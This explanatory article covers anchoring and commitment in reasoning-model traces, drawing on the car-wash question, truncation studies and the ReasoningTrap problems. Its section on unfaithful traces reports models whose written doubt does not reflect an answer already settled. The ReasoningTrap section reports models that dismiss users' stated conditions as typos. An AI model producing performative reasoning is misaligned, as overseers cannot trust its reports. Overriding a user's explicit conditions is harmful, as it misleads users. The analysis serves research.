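# Anchoring on a first interpretation of the problem in reasoning-model traces

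## What does it mean for a reasoning model to anchor on its first reading?

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought, the reasoning trace, before they answer. The model can revise its approach as it writes the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a model that restates the question, tries approaches, checks results and drops approaches that fail. Anchoring is a failure of this process in which the model keeps an early interpretation, method or answer when later evidence should have changed it.

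A question that spread on social media in February 2026 illustrates the pattern. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chat assistants in the original post said to walk. A later test of 53 models found only five that consistently answered correctly.

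The assistants also defended the advice. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* prints a ChatGPT reply to a 40-metre version of the question. According to the reply, walking takes about 30 seconds, while driving probably takes longer once you have started the car, moved it and parked. The reply adds that cold starts burn fuel and are hard on the engine, and that walking avoids manoeuvring. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces another chatbot's reply, which describes the question as trickier than it sounds, gives three numbered reasons for walking, and allows for driving only if the user has trouble walking.

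In an exchange like this, a model can become fixed on a reading, an approach or an answer. The reading is what the model takes the question to be asking, including its conditions and limits. The approach is the method it uses under that reading, and the answer is the result. In the ChatGPT reply, the reading is that a person has to cover 40 metres. The model tries several approaches under that reading, comparing travel time, engine wear, fuel and bother, so someone counting changes of method would score its reasoning as fairly flexible. But it never changes the reading, under which every comparison favours walking. If it had read the question as how to get a car to a car wash, it would have had no reason to compare walking with driving.

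The same model can arrive at either reading of an identical prompt. Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* quotes Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoning in one run that the car needs to be at the car wash, and in another that 50 metres takes less than a minute on foot.

A model can also keep its first answer after correcting its reading of the problem. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question under a long set of instructions, some of which pushed the model to state its point first. In one run it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then a step-by-step breakdown that correctly noted that the car had to be there. Jo ran these trials with the model's thinking mode off, so the example comes from a visible reply, not a reasoning trace. A reasoning model has a chance to correct its reading before it writes anything for the user.

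A model anchors on its first reading when it keeps that reading despite later evidence that should have corrected it. Without such evidence, a wrong first reading is only a mistake. A model that keeps a correct first reading through ten re-checks has done nothing wrong, however repetitive the trace looks. Commitment is a neutral term for the point after which a reading, approach or answer no longer changes, whether or not later evidence should have changed it.

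The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as people starting from an irrelevant piece of information, often a number, and adjusting too little away from it. The Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method blocks a better one, is a closer match for a model anchoring on its first reading. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) and *MedEinst* (2026), a test of medical diagnosis, both apply the term "Einstellung" to language models.

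### How an early sentence becomes evidence for the later ones

Most of the leading models are autoregressive, as Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, note. They write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole output:

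$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before that position. Together $x$ and $y_{<t}$ make up the prefix. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the prefix, the software picks one, and that token is added to the prefix and stays there. Nothing in the formula marks the user's words as more trustworthy than the model's own, so the model treats them differently only if it learned to in training. So once the model has written a sentence like "this is a very short distance", that sentence works as a premise for everything after it.

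An earlier pilot study on the car-wash question shows what this might look like. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with instructions to work through four headings: Situation, Task, Action, Result. The Task line was mainly about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 runs that ended in "drive", and about the person in the three that failed. The model wrote this line before recommending anything, and Jo takes it as the mechanism behind the answer. That may well be right, but because the model wrote the line itself, whatever led it to focus on the person could also have led it to the wrong answer. Separating these explanations requires an injection, in which the experimenter writes the line, places it at the start of the model's trace and lets the model continue from there.

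A model cannot delete a mistake from its reasoning trace. It can only write an objection after it ("Wait, the car has to be there"), and both then stay in the prefix. Wang and colleagues call this the autoregressive curse. Conditioning on the prefix favours text consistent with what is already there, but that includes the user's question, which the model can draw on at any token, and any objection it has written. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they describe early errors as growing until the whole line of reasoning inevitably collapses. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is and how often models abandon an early mistake despite it.

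One rough model of the pull appears in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026). Let $\bar{q}$ be the chance that a step fails when everything before it is correct, and let $c$ measure how much each earlier error adds to the risk. The chance of failure at step $t$ is then roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With a 1% base rate and $c = 0.05$, numbers chosen here only for illustration, step 50 fails about 11% of the time. The paper doesn't fit either constant to data and presents the formula as a qualitative approximation. The formula also assumes that the effect of an error persists, so it doesn't cover traces in which the model successfully corrects itself.

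A few systems are exceptions and can revise what they have written. *Reviser* (2026) describes small research models that write and edit through cursor actions, including deletion. The self-correcting versions delete about three times per hundred new tokens, mostly to remove improbable words, which the paper calls local clean-up. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts from a block of random tokens and refines the whole block over repeated passes, so it can change an earlier word to fit a later one. But each block has a fixed length and, as Engels and colleagues explain, the system appends each finished block to the prompt before starting the next, so in a long trace even this model builds on text it can no longer change.

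### The parts of a DeepSeek-R1 trace

DeepSeek-R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) worked through its traces by hand to find their recurring parts. They then had GPT-4o label 400 traces from four kinds of task, and manually inspected the labels.

A trace begins with a problem definition, in which the model restates the problem and typically finishes with a sentence such as "I need to find ...". The model then makes its first full attempt, called the bloom cycle, in which it breaks the problem into parts, solves them and reaches an interim answer. This is usually the longest cycle. Any number of reconsideration cycles follow, opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively". The trace ends with a final decision, where the model states that it is confident and gives the answer.

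The definition, where the model states its reading of the problem, is brief and about the same length whatever the task. Most of the difference in length between tasks comes from the cycles of reconsideration that follow, so extra effort on a harder kind of task goes mainly into those cycles.

Two of the published traces show what happens to the first reading in later cycles. The first is a school problem in which a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. R1 takes "half that much" to mean half the blue, which gives 1 bolt of white and a total of 3. It then reopens the reading more than once. It writes "Is there another way to interpret this?" and considers whether the phrase could mean half of the total, but returns to 3 each time. The first reading was correct, so keeping it did no harm, but it is hard to tell from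 the text alone whether R1 was really checking the reading or just repeating a habit of phrasing. Marjanović and colleagues call this repeated reconsideration "rumination", and they found that the model's statements of confidence do not predict whether it will stop.

In the second, eight people sit at a round table and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 first treats the three as a single block and gets 5! × 3! = 720 arrangements, which is right. In a later cycle it fixes Pierre's seat, puts Rosa and Thomas on either side, and gets 2 × 5! = 240. This changes the reading as well as the approach, because it counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle, a condition the problem never set. R1 doesn't note the change in its trace. It asks which number is correct, returns to 240 in cycle 13, starts on a formula in cycle 18 and drops it (a habit some authors call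 underthinking, though the term is disputed), and by cycle 20 has a third figure, 480. Reading and approach are easy to tell apart in the car-wash example, but in mathematics a new method can also change the reading.

The study's main measurements don't establish how often the later cycles reopen the problem definition. They cover the length of the cycles and the amount of repetition in them, which rises as mathematics problems get harder. The study describes the later cycles qualitatively as typically verifying the interim answer, with a new interpretation occasionally appearing and sometimes being dropped halfway.

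Not all reasoning models produce traces with this structure. Marjanović and colleagues point out that DeepSeek probably filtered R1's training data heavily and had people correct some of it, so the structure may partly reflect DeepSeek's preferences. They also looked at two newer models on mathematics problems. Qwen3's traces are longer but have much the same structure, while OpenAI's gpt-oss writes far shorter traces without the cycles of reconsideration.

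### What the experiments measure, and on which models

Most experiments in this field measure the model's answer or its approach. To measure the answer, an experimenter can cut off a trace at several points, make the model answer immediately each time (forced-answer truncation), and see when the answer stops changing. To measure the approach, an experimenter can have a second model label the method used in each part of the trace. The model's reading of the problem is harder to measure, and experimenters who conclude from a fixed answer that the reading is also fixed are making an inference.

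The car-wash question shows how that inference goes wrong in both directions. A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car must be there, or it may just favour driving as the safe reply. To tell which, Li and colleagues suggest asking the same model whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card, and checking if it still answers "drive". A model that answers "walk" may also have taken the condition into account. Roughly a tenth of the failures in Jo's first study acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of them told the user to drive through the wash bay on arrival, even though the user would have arrived on foot. Scoring only the answers would group that reply with the ones that never mention the car.

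Reading the trace helps, although R1's final answer does not always follow from its trace. But outsiders usually can't read the traces of the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide written around GPT-5.5, states that the company offers a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Google also returns summaries of Gemini's thoughts. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on its recent models. A summary keeps the main ideas, but it can easily omit the one early clause where the model settled on its reading.

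Hidden traces also limit what an outsider can change. If a user types text into one of Claude's empty thinking fields and sends it back to Anthropic's servers, the server ignores the text and restores the original reasoning from an encrypted copy. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, a researcher can stop the trace at any token, rewrite a sentence and let the model continue. Most of the evidence on anchoring therefore comes from R1, Qwen3, gpt-oss and related models.

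## How early do reasoning models settle on an answer?

To measure how early a model settles on an answer, researchers usually use forced-answer truncation. They cut a finished trace at different points, and at each cut they close the reasoning, add the opening words of an answer and have the model complete it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) gives a typical prompt: the problem, the trace so far, the marker that ends the model's thinking, and the words "The final answer is" with an empty box to fill. The model can generate at most 64 tokens in response, which leaves little room for further reasoning.

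A model can give the right answer early in its reasoning before it has settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which uses multi-digit arithmetic, distinguishes whether the model can give the right answer when its reasoning is cut off at a given point from whether the answer stays right at every later cut. A model that gives the right answer a fifth of the way through, loses it, and recovers it near the end has the answer available early but commits to it late.

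### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence. They used three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) and four problem sets: MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025 for mathematics, ZebraLogic for logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond for graduate-level science.

A trace of $n$ sentences gives $n+1$ forced answers, because the first comes at step 0, before any reasoning. The step confidence $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to its leading answer after $i$ sentences, judged by the answer's first token. From it Scalena and colleagues define the gain at each step, the commitment boundary $i^*$, which is the step with the largest gain, and a threshold $\tau$:

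$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} \Delta_i, \qquad \tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with the full trace. If its confidence is at or below $\tau$, the model counts as having no guess yet. If its confidence is above $\tau$, the forced answer is a final guess if it matches the answer at the end of the trace, and a mid-guess otherwise.

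Take an invented trace of five sentences:

| Sentences so far | Confidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Here $\tau$ is 0.20 + ½(0.91 − 0.20) = 0.555, and the boundary falls at step 3 of 5. The last two sentences together add 0.03.

Real traces often have this shape, though the jump is usually less extreme. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. Where this gain occurred depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often settled after 13–23% of the trace, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The definition of $i^*$ allows the answer to change afterwards, so Scalena and colleagues checked whether it did. Confidence stayed above $\tau$ after the boundary, and in gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces nearly all the later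 guesses matched the final answer.

They call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning the steps accompany the answer without affecting it. Many of these steps look like checking. Sentences opening with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

To test whether the later steps have no effect, Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces, shifting each chosen number by up to five. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they corrupted the same share after it. With half the numbers corrupted, the figures were 27% and 72%.

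The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. When they corrupted the text before the boundary, they also cut the trace off there, so the model could not repair the damage in later text. But they kept the whole trace, including the intact derivation, when they corrupted the text after the boundary. The later steps also have some influence when they are wrong enough, since 72% is well short of 100%.

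The choice of traces matters more. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for a question the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. The first rule removes many questions on which the model had settled before it wrote anything, so the boundary positions leave out these earliest commitments. The second, taken literally, leaves mostly traces that end in the right answer. In those traces, settling early is harmless and the remaining steps only take extra time. Anchoring requires the model to keep a wrong answer despite contrary evidence, and this sample can contain few such cases.

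In many traces, the model did not keep the first answer it became confident in. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces included at least one confident mid-guess before the boundary, as did about 65% of its GPQA-Diamond traces and nearly all of its ZebraLogic traces. On MATH-500, traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without.

Some mid-guesses may not be real hypotheses, though. Gemma 4 often wrote intermediate figures such as the 21 in 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, and a model forced to answer halfway through a sum may report the running total. Separate gpt-oss-20b traces of the same MATH-500 problem shared most of their mid-guesses. This could be because the problem has a few tempting wrong answers, or because every solution passes through the same partial results.

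### The answer settles earlier on some tasks than on others

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also made the model answer after every sentence, but they took the last change of answer as the point of decision, instead of the largest gain in confidence. They kept the questions that the model could answer without reasoning. Averaging over four kinds of task, they report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries and the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change.

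These averages combine tasks that behave very differently. Before any smoothing to remove brief flips, the results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7% | 0.21 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 3.59 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 |

When choosing a tool, the model nearly always named the same one before its first sentence of reasoning and after its last. In mathematics, about four answers in five changed during reasoning. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points on the numeric problems and by about 15 on the multiple-choice questions. The claim in the paper's title that models decide early therefore fits tool choice well but numeric mathematics poorly.

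Results on harder benchmarks are mixed. On problems from the 2026 AIME competition, the answer changed 14 times on average, and the last change came with only about 16% of the trace remaining. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the answer never changed in 39.2% of cases. Accuracy was only 5.2%, so on at least 34% of the questions the model started with a wrong answer and kept it to the end. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of the knowledge needed to answer, because nothing in the model's reasoning would then lead it to change its answer.

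### When the settled answer is wrong

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied only the errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, made after reasoning through multiple-choice questions about images. They scored every option at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace. They counted an error as settled at the first checkpoint where the wrong option the model eventually chose scored highest and remained highest at every later checkpoint.

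Averaged over five sets of questions, 33.8% of the errors had settled by the midpoint, and the rest settled later. The average scores shifted sooner. The right option began slightly ahead, at 0.285 to 0.268, but by the 25% mark the wrong one led by 0.285 to 0.266. Average scores can shift early while most individual traces are still undecided, so they make the process look faster than it is.

The same study comes closest to showing that the model had contrary evidence and failed to use it. Pan and colleagues replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one, kept the trace unchanged, and measured how much the original image raised each option's score. The image's contribution grew from 0.036 at the start of the trace to 0.074 at the end for the right option, and fell from 0.026 to 0.015 for the wrong one. So the image was still raising the right option's score more when the model,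 with its own trace in context, chose the wrong option.

Pan and colleagues then left the trace untouched and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to the relevant parts of the image as it wrote its answer. Depending on the benchmark, this corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers and made 1% to 3% of the right ones wrong. The written text seems to have outweighed the image in some cases, but most errors remained. They treat their measurements of the image's contribution as correlational.

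In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain a model was at each token, for example by the gap in probability between its two most likely next tokens, rather than asking it for intermediate answers. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the first 128, 256 or up to 2,048 tokens whether the final answer would be wrong. If some early stretch predicted failure better than the whole trace did, they called the failures committed, reasoning that the model had taken a wrong path early and the later tokens only added noise. If the whole trace predicted failure best, they called the failures persistent, meaning that uncertainty kept building to the end.

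They classified 23 combinations of model and problem set, 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. The label applies to the combination, not to any single trace. For instance, gpt-oss-20b's failures were labeled committed on MATH-500 but persistent on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are not reasoning models.

The distinction is useful, but this evidence for it is thin. In the committed cases, the classifier picked out failures better from the early stretch than from the whole trace, by a pooled 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 14 cases showed a positive difference, but they were classed as committed because they did. Thoria and colleagues also compared six lengths of early stretch and kept the best.

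Thoria and colleagues drew 15 attempts per question from three models on GPQA-Diamond, including one whose failures they had classed as committed. In all three, agreement between attempts predicted failure much better than token uncertainty did, at about 0.78 against 0.42 on the same scale. This is in tension with the idea of commitment, because a model that locks onto a wrong path should tend to give the same wrong answer each time, which would make agreement a poor predictor of failure.

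The method also measures when a failure becomes detectable, which may not be when the model settles on an answer. A hard question could make a model uncertain from its opening lines, so the failure might be detectable before the model has chosen an approach.

### What a forced answer leaves out

Stopping a model early can make thinking look more helpful than it is. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the car-wash question on an open-weight model with its thinking mode on. In the first run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model settled on the wrong answer in 45–95% of attempts, depending on the condition, and thinking seemed to help. But of the 35 attempts that gave no clear recommendation, 31 had run out of tokens mid-thought. With 4,096 tokens, no attempt was cut short, the error rate rose to 85–100%, and the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared.

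Deliberate truncation has a subtler problem, because the added words push the model to answer when it would otherwise have kept reasoning. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, measured this effect by forcing an answer from a partial trace and also letting the model continue freely from the same point eight times. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a tenth of the way through the trace, the forced answer was right on 34% of problems. At least six of the eight free continuations reached the right answer on about 70% of problems.

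One of their problems is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50. The model gave 50 when forced to answer at the 10% mark and again at the 80% mark, yet all eight free continuations from the 10% mark were right. Another problem is to find $\sqrt{f(f(f(f(1))))}$ for $f(x) = 2^x$. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, which is only $f(f(1))$. Someone reading only the forced answers would conclude that the model had settled on 50 or 4 and later switched, when it may just have been partway through the working.

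Free continuation has the opposite weakness, since the model may solve the problem afresh without using the partial trace. On MATH-500, eight attempts from scratch scored within 1.4 percentage points of eight continuations from the 10% mark, so a correct continuation there is weak evidence that the model had already settled on its answer. The partial trace did contribute on GPQA-Diamond, where attempts from scratch scored 14–20 points lower than Wang and Zhu's method of stopping early and taking the majority answer from the continuations.

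The two methods also give different results on what determines the timing. Wang and Zhu found that the right answer became reliably reachable after 13% of the trace on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 63% on the hardest. Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than task difficulty, but they had excluded questions that models could answer without reasoning, which removed many of the easy cases where the effect of difficulty would show.

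Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their added words are a "soft intervention", and that their boundary marks the answer a model would commit to if forced to answer at that point. They also caution that the later steps may have effects a forced answer can't reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing it for a follow-up question.

Those later steps sometimes change the answer for the worse. Wang and Zhu found 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got right when they stopped it early but wrong with its full trace. In each, the full trace reached the right answer and then replaced it. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, agreement on the right answer among free continuations fell from 81% at the midpoint of the trace to 68% at the 90% mark. The selection rule in Scalena and colleagues' study would tend to exclude traces like these, because they don't end with the model confident in the right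 answer, and this may partly explain why the later steps seemed to have so little effect.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) truncates reasoning traces to track how models interpret the word "some", rather than which answer they favour. In everyday speech "some" usually implies "not all", while in logic it means only "at least one". EXAONE-Deep took the everyday reading in 61.5% of items after 128 tokens of reasoning, but in 17.9% by the end of its traces. Nemotron-Nano-9B's rate fell from 64.1% to 11.5%. Most of the other models tested showed the same pattern, so an early reading doesn't always last. The measurement is less reliable for Qwen3.5-9B, which often gave no valid answer when cut off.

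### Why a trace may not report how the model reached its answer

A model produces each token by passing numbers, called activations, through many layers. Those activations can carry information that never appears in the trace, including a likely answer. Training usually rewards reasoning models mainly for a correct final answer, so they have little incentive to report when they reached it. The trace can therefore be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe the computation that produced the answer.

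In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the information in the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b with the information in their written reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. They also forced the model to answer at the same points, and had a second language model read the text so far and name any answer the reasoning had reached.

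On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers could identify the final choice from early in the trace, well before the reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, where questions need several steps of working, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates, particularly for R1.

One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. R1's probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option before the model had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed. On a question about Python 3, R1 first favoured the answer that fits Python 2. But at step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to the right answer.

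A probe alone shows that the activations contain the answer, but not that the model uses it. The forced answers on the MMLU questions are evidence that the model does use it, because the model itself could produce its final choice from a short prefix.

Some of the visible doubt in a trace can be real even if the trace is unfaithful. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as frequent per step in those traces as in the rest. This is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' finding that "wait" and "but" are as common after the boundary as before it, because Boppana and colleagues compared different traces, while Scalena and colleagues compared two parts of the same trace. A trace with many reconsiderations is more likely to come from a question the model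 was unsure about, but a particular "wait" doesn't show that the model is still undecided at that point.

Boppana and colleagues also found no consistent link in timing between written reconsiderations and shifts in the probe's output. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, while gpt-oss-120b's tended to come before one, as would be expected if writing down the doubt helped change the answer.

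## Do models misread the problem, or override what they have read?

A reasoning model can reach a wrong answer by misreading the problem or by overriding what it has read correctly. After a misreading, its later steps may all be sound but answer a different question. A model that overrides the problem states a condition correctly near the start of its trace, then reasons as though the condition weren't there. Forced answers and probes can't distinguish these failures, because both end in the same wrong answer. To tell them apart, researchers need to use problems with a known condition and check whether the trace mentions it.

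### Familiar problems with one condition changed

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of such problems called ReasoningTrap. It has 164 altered versions of well-known problems, 84 in mathematics and 80 logic puzzles. For the mathematics set, a language model proposed five altered versions of each problem from AIME and the hardest level of MATH500, and the researchers kept only those that passed checks by a second model and a human annotator. Of 450 altered AIME problems, 34 passed both checks. Each altered problem looks like the original but needs a different solution, often a much shorter one.

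One puzzle changes Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each pair keeps producing new pairs and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence, by making the starting pair "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A non-reasoning model gave that answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and worked out the Fibonacci sequence. In another puzzle, the prompt included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

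Jang and colleagues sort these failures into three patterns. In interpretation overload, the model proposes several readings of a plain question and switches between them. In input distrust, it assumes that the user made a typo or translation mistake. In partial instruction attention, it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones. Input distrust is a clear case of overriding, because the model must notice a condition before it can call it a typo. Partial instruction attention could equally be misreading or overriding. Interpretation overload is the opposite of settling too early on one reading.

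### Did the model register the condition?

To separate misreading from overriding, Jang and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini the first 15 paragraphs of each response and asked whether any part resembled a step of the correct solution. If it did, they counted the model as having registered the altered condition. They then scored accuracy on those runs alone, a measure they call p-pass@1:

$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k \, \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_k = a_k^*]}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k}$$

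Here $N$ is the number of runs, $p_k$ is 1 if the model registered the condition in run $k$ and 0 if it didn't, $\hat{a}_k$ is its answer, and $a_k^*$ is the correct one. A low score means the model often registers the condition and still gets the problem wrong.

On the altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B registered the condition in 81.8% of runs, compared with 75.6% for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the runs where each model registered the condition, QwQ answered correctly 49.2% of the time and Qwen2.5 59.1%. The error bars on these accuracies are about ±7 points for QwQ and ±8 for Qwen2.5, so the ranges overlap.

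Converting the published percentages back into counts of runs shows where the errors came from. The table also includes Qwen3-32B on the puzzles, where the contrast is much sharper.

| Model and problems | Registered, right | Registered, wrong | Not registered, right | Not registered, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, AIME | 243 | 168 | 6 | 127 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 219 | 226 | 12 | 87 |
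| Qwen3-32B, thinking off, puzzles | 801 | 277 | 65 | 137 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on, puzzles | 472 | 761 | 4 | 43 |

On AIME, the two models made similar numbers of errors (295 and 313), but QwQ made more of them after registering the condition. On the puzzles, turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking cut the number of errors in which it missed the condition from 137 to 43 but raised the number in which it registered the condition from 277 to 761.

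The judging method may exaggerate this shift. A non-reasoning model writes a short response, so the 15 paragraphs the judge reads may cover its whole solution, and a run that goes wrong is less likely to resemble the correct solution anywhere in them. The judge would count that run as not registered, and p-pass@1 would exclude it. With a reasoning model, the judge reads only the opening, where the model is still restating the problem. The AIME comparison depends heavily on the judge, because without it the two models' accuracy is nearly the same (45.8% and 42.5%). On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy fell from 67.7% to 37.2% with thinking on, so that comparison does not depend heavily on the judge.

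Three of the six sample mathematics problems in the paper also have faulty answers in the key. For the equation $\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$, the key accepts $x = -1$, which makes the denominator zero. For another problem, it gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third problem is to find a least value that doesn't exist. A model that solved such a problem correctly would count as having overridden it, which would tend to put the model that is better at mathematics at a disadvantage when two are compared.

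The puzzles have simpler answers, but their scoring has gaps too. In one, an attendant must make space for a new car in a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces. The expected answer is to use an empty space, but moving every car along by one, as in the well-known infinite hotel puzzle, would also work.

The pattern also does not hold for every pair of models. QwQ-32B solved more of the puzzles overall than its non-reasoning partner, 38% to 30%, because it missed the condition much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% on the puzzles with thinking on or off. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini registered the condition less often than the non-reasoning ChatGPT-4o on all three problem sets, though this may only be because OpenAI withholds their raw traces, which leaves a judge less to read.

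### When the familiar solution takes over

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of each trace followed the familiar solution. They converted every paragraph into a vector that represents its meaning, and compared it with the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original:

$$S = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big]$$

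where $P$ is the number of paragraphs, $r_i$ is the vector for paragraph $i$, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If 9 of a trace's 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 0.45.

Accuracy barely changed up to a ratio of about 0.4 and fell steeply above that. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on. So a model can apparently try the familiar method for a while without harm. However, these are correlations, and the measure can't distinguish a paragraph that uses the familiar method from one that considers and rejects it.

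Stopping the model early gives more direct evidence. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered AIME problems and fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original ones. The altered problems are often easier, which explains why a short trace can be enough for them, but not why a longer one does worse. Most likely, the model could often have answered correctly early on but then reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

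More thinking can help on these problems, though. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 26.5% to 38.5%.

Jang and colleagues tried three wordings of a hint telling Qwen3-32B that the problem has no typos. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%. Distrust of the input probably accounts for some of the errors, but most of them remained, which suggests that it is not the only cause.

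In the rabbit trace, the model first read the problem correctly, then replaced that reading with a familiar template. This resembles the Einstellung effect, but it is nearly the reverse of anchoring on a wrong first reading, because the model should have kept its first reading. Asking a model to reconsider the question might therefore help after a misreading but do harm after a correct reading, by giving the model another chance to find reasons to ignore the condition.

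In the rabbit trace, the template may instead have guided the model from its first token, and the restated condition may be little more than copied text. If so, the model did anchor, but on a reading it never wrote down. The judge's test can't rule this out because it checks only for similar wording, and a model can repeat "permanently infertile" without treating it as binding.

### A deciding fact that never becomes a condition

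The car-wash question leaves the condition unstated, so the model has to supply it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (July 2026) tests Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on a 100-metre version in 210 runs, half of them with thinking on. The runs cover five sets of instructions, from no instructions to a role, a user profile and a required answer format. The model recommended walking in 194 runs and driving in 10, and gave no clear recommendation in 6.

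Thinking helped a little. About 9% of runs with thinking on gave the correct answer (nine runs), compared with 1% with it off (one run). A user profile stating that the car was in the driveway helped little if at all. With the profile, the answer was still to walk in all 20 sampled runs without thinking and in 17 of 20 with it.

The model was wrong in every run when its instructions gave it a role and required the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result. The paper's explanation is that the early slot for an action commits the model to an answer. But with no instructions, the model was wrong in 17 of 20 sampled runs in each mode, so the format accounts for at most three more errors in each. With thinking on, the model was also wrong in 17 of 20 runs when the instructions combined the format with the user profile.

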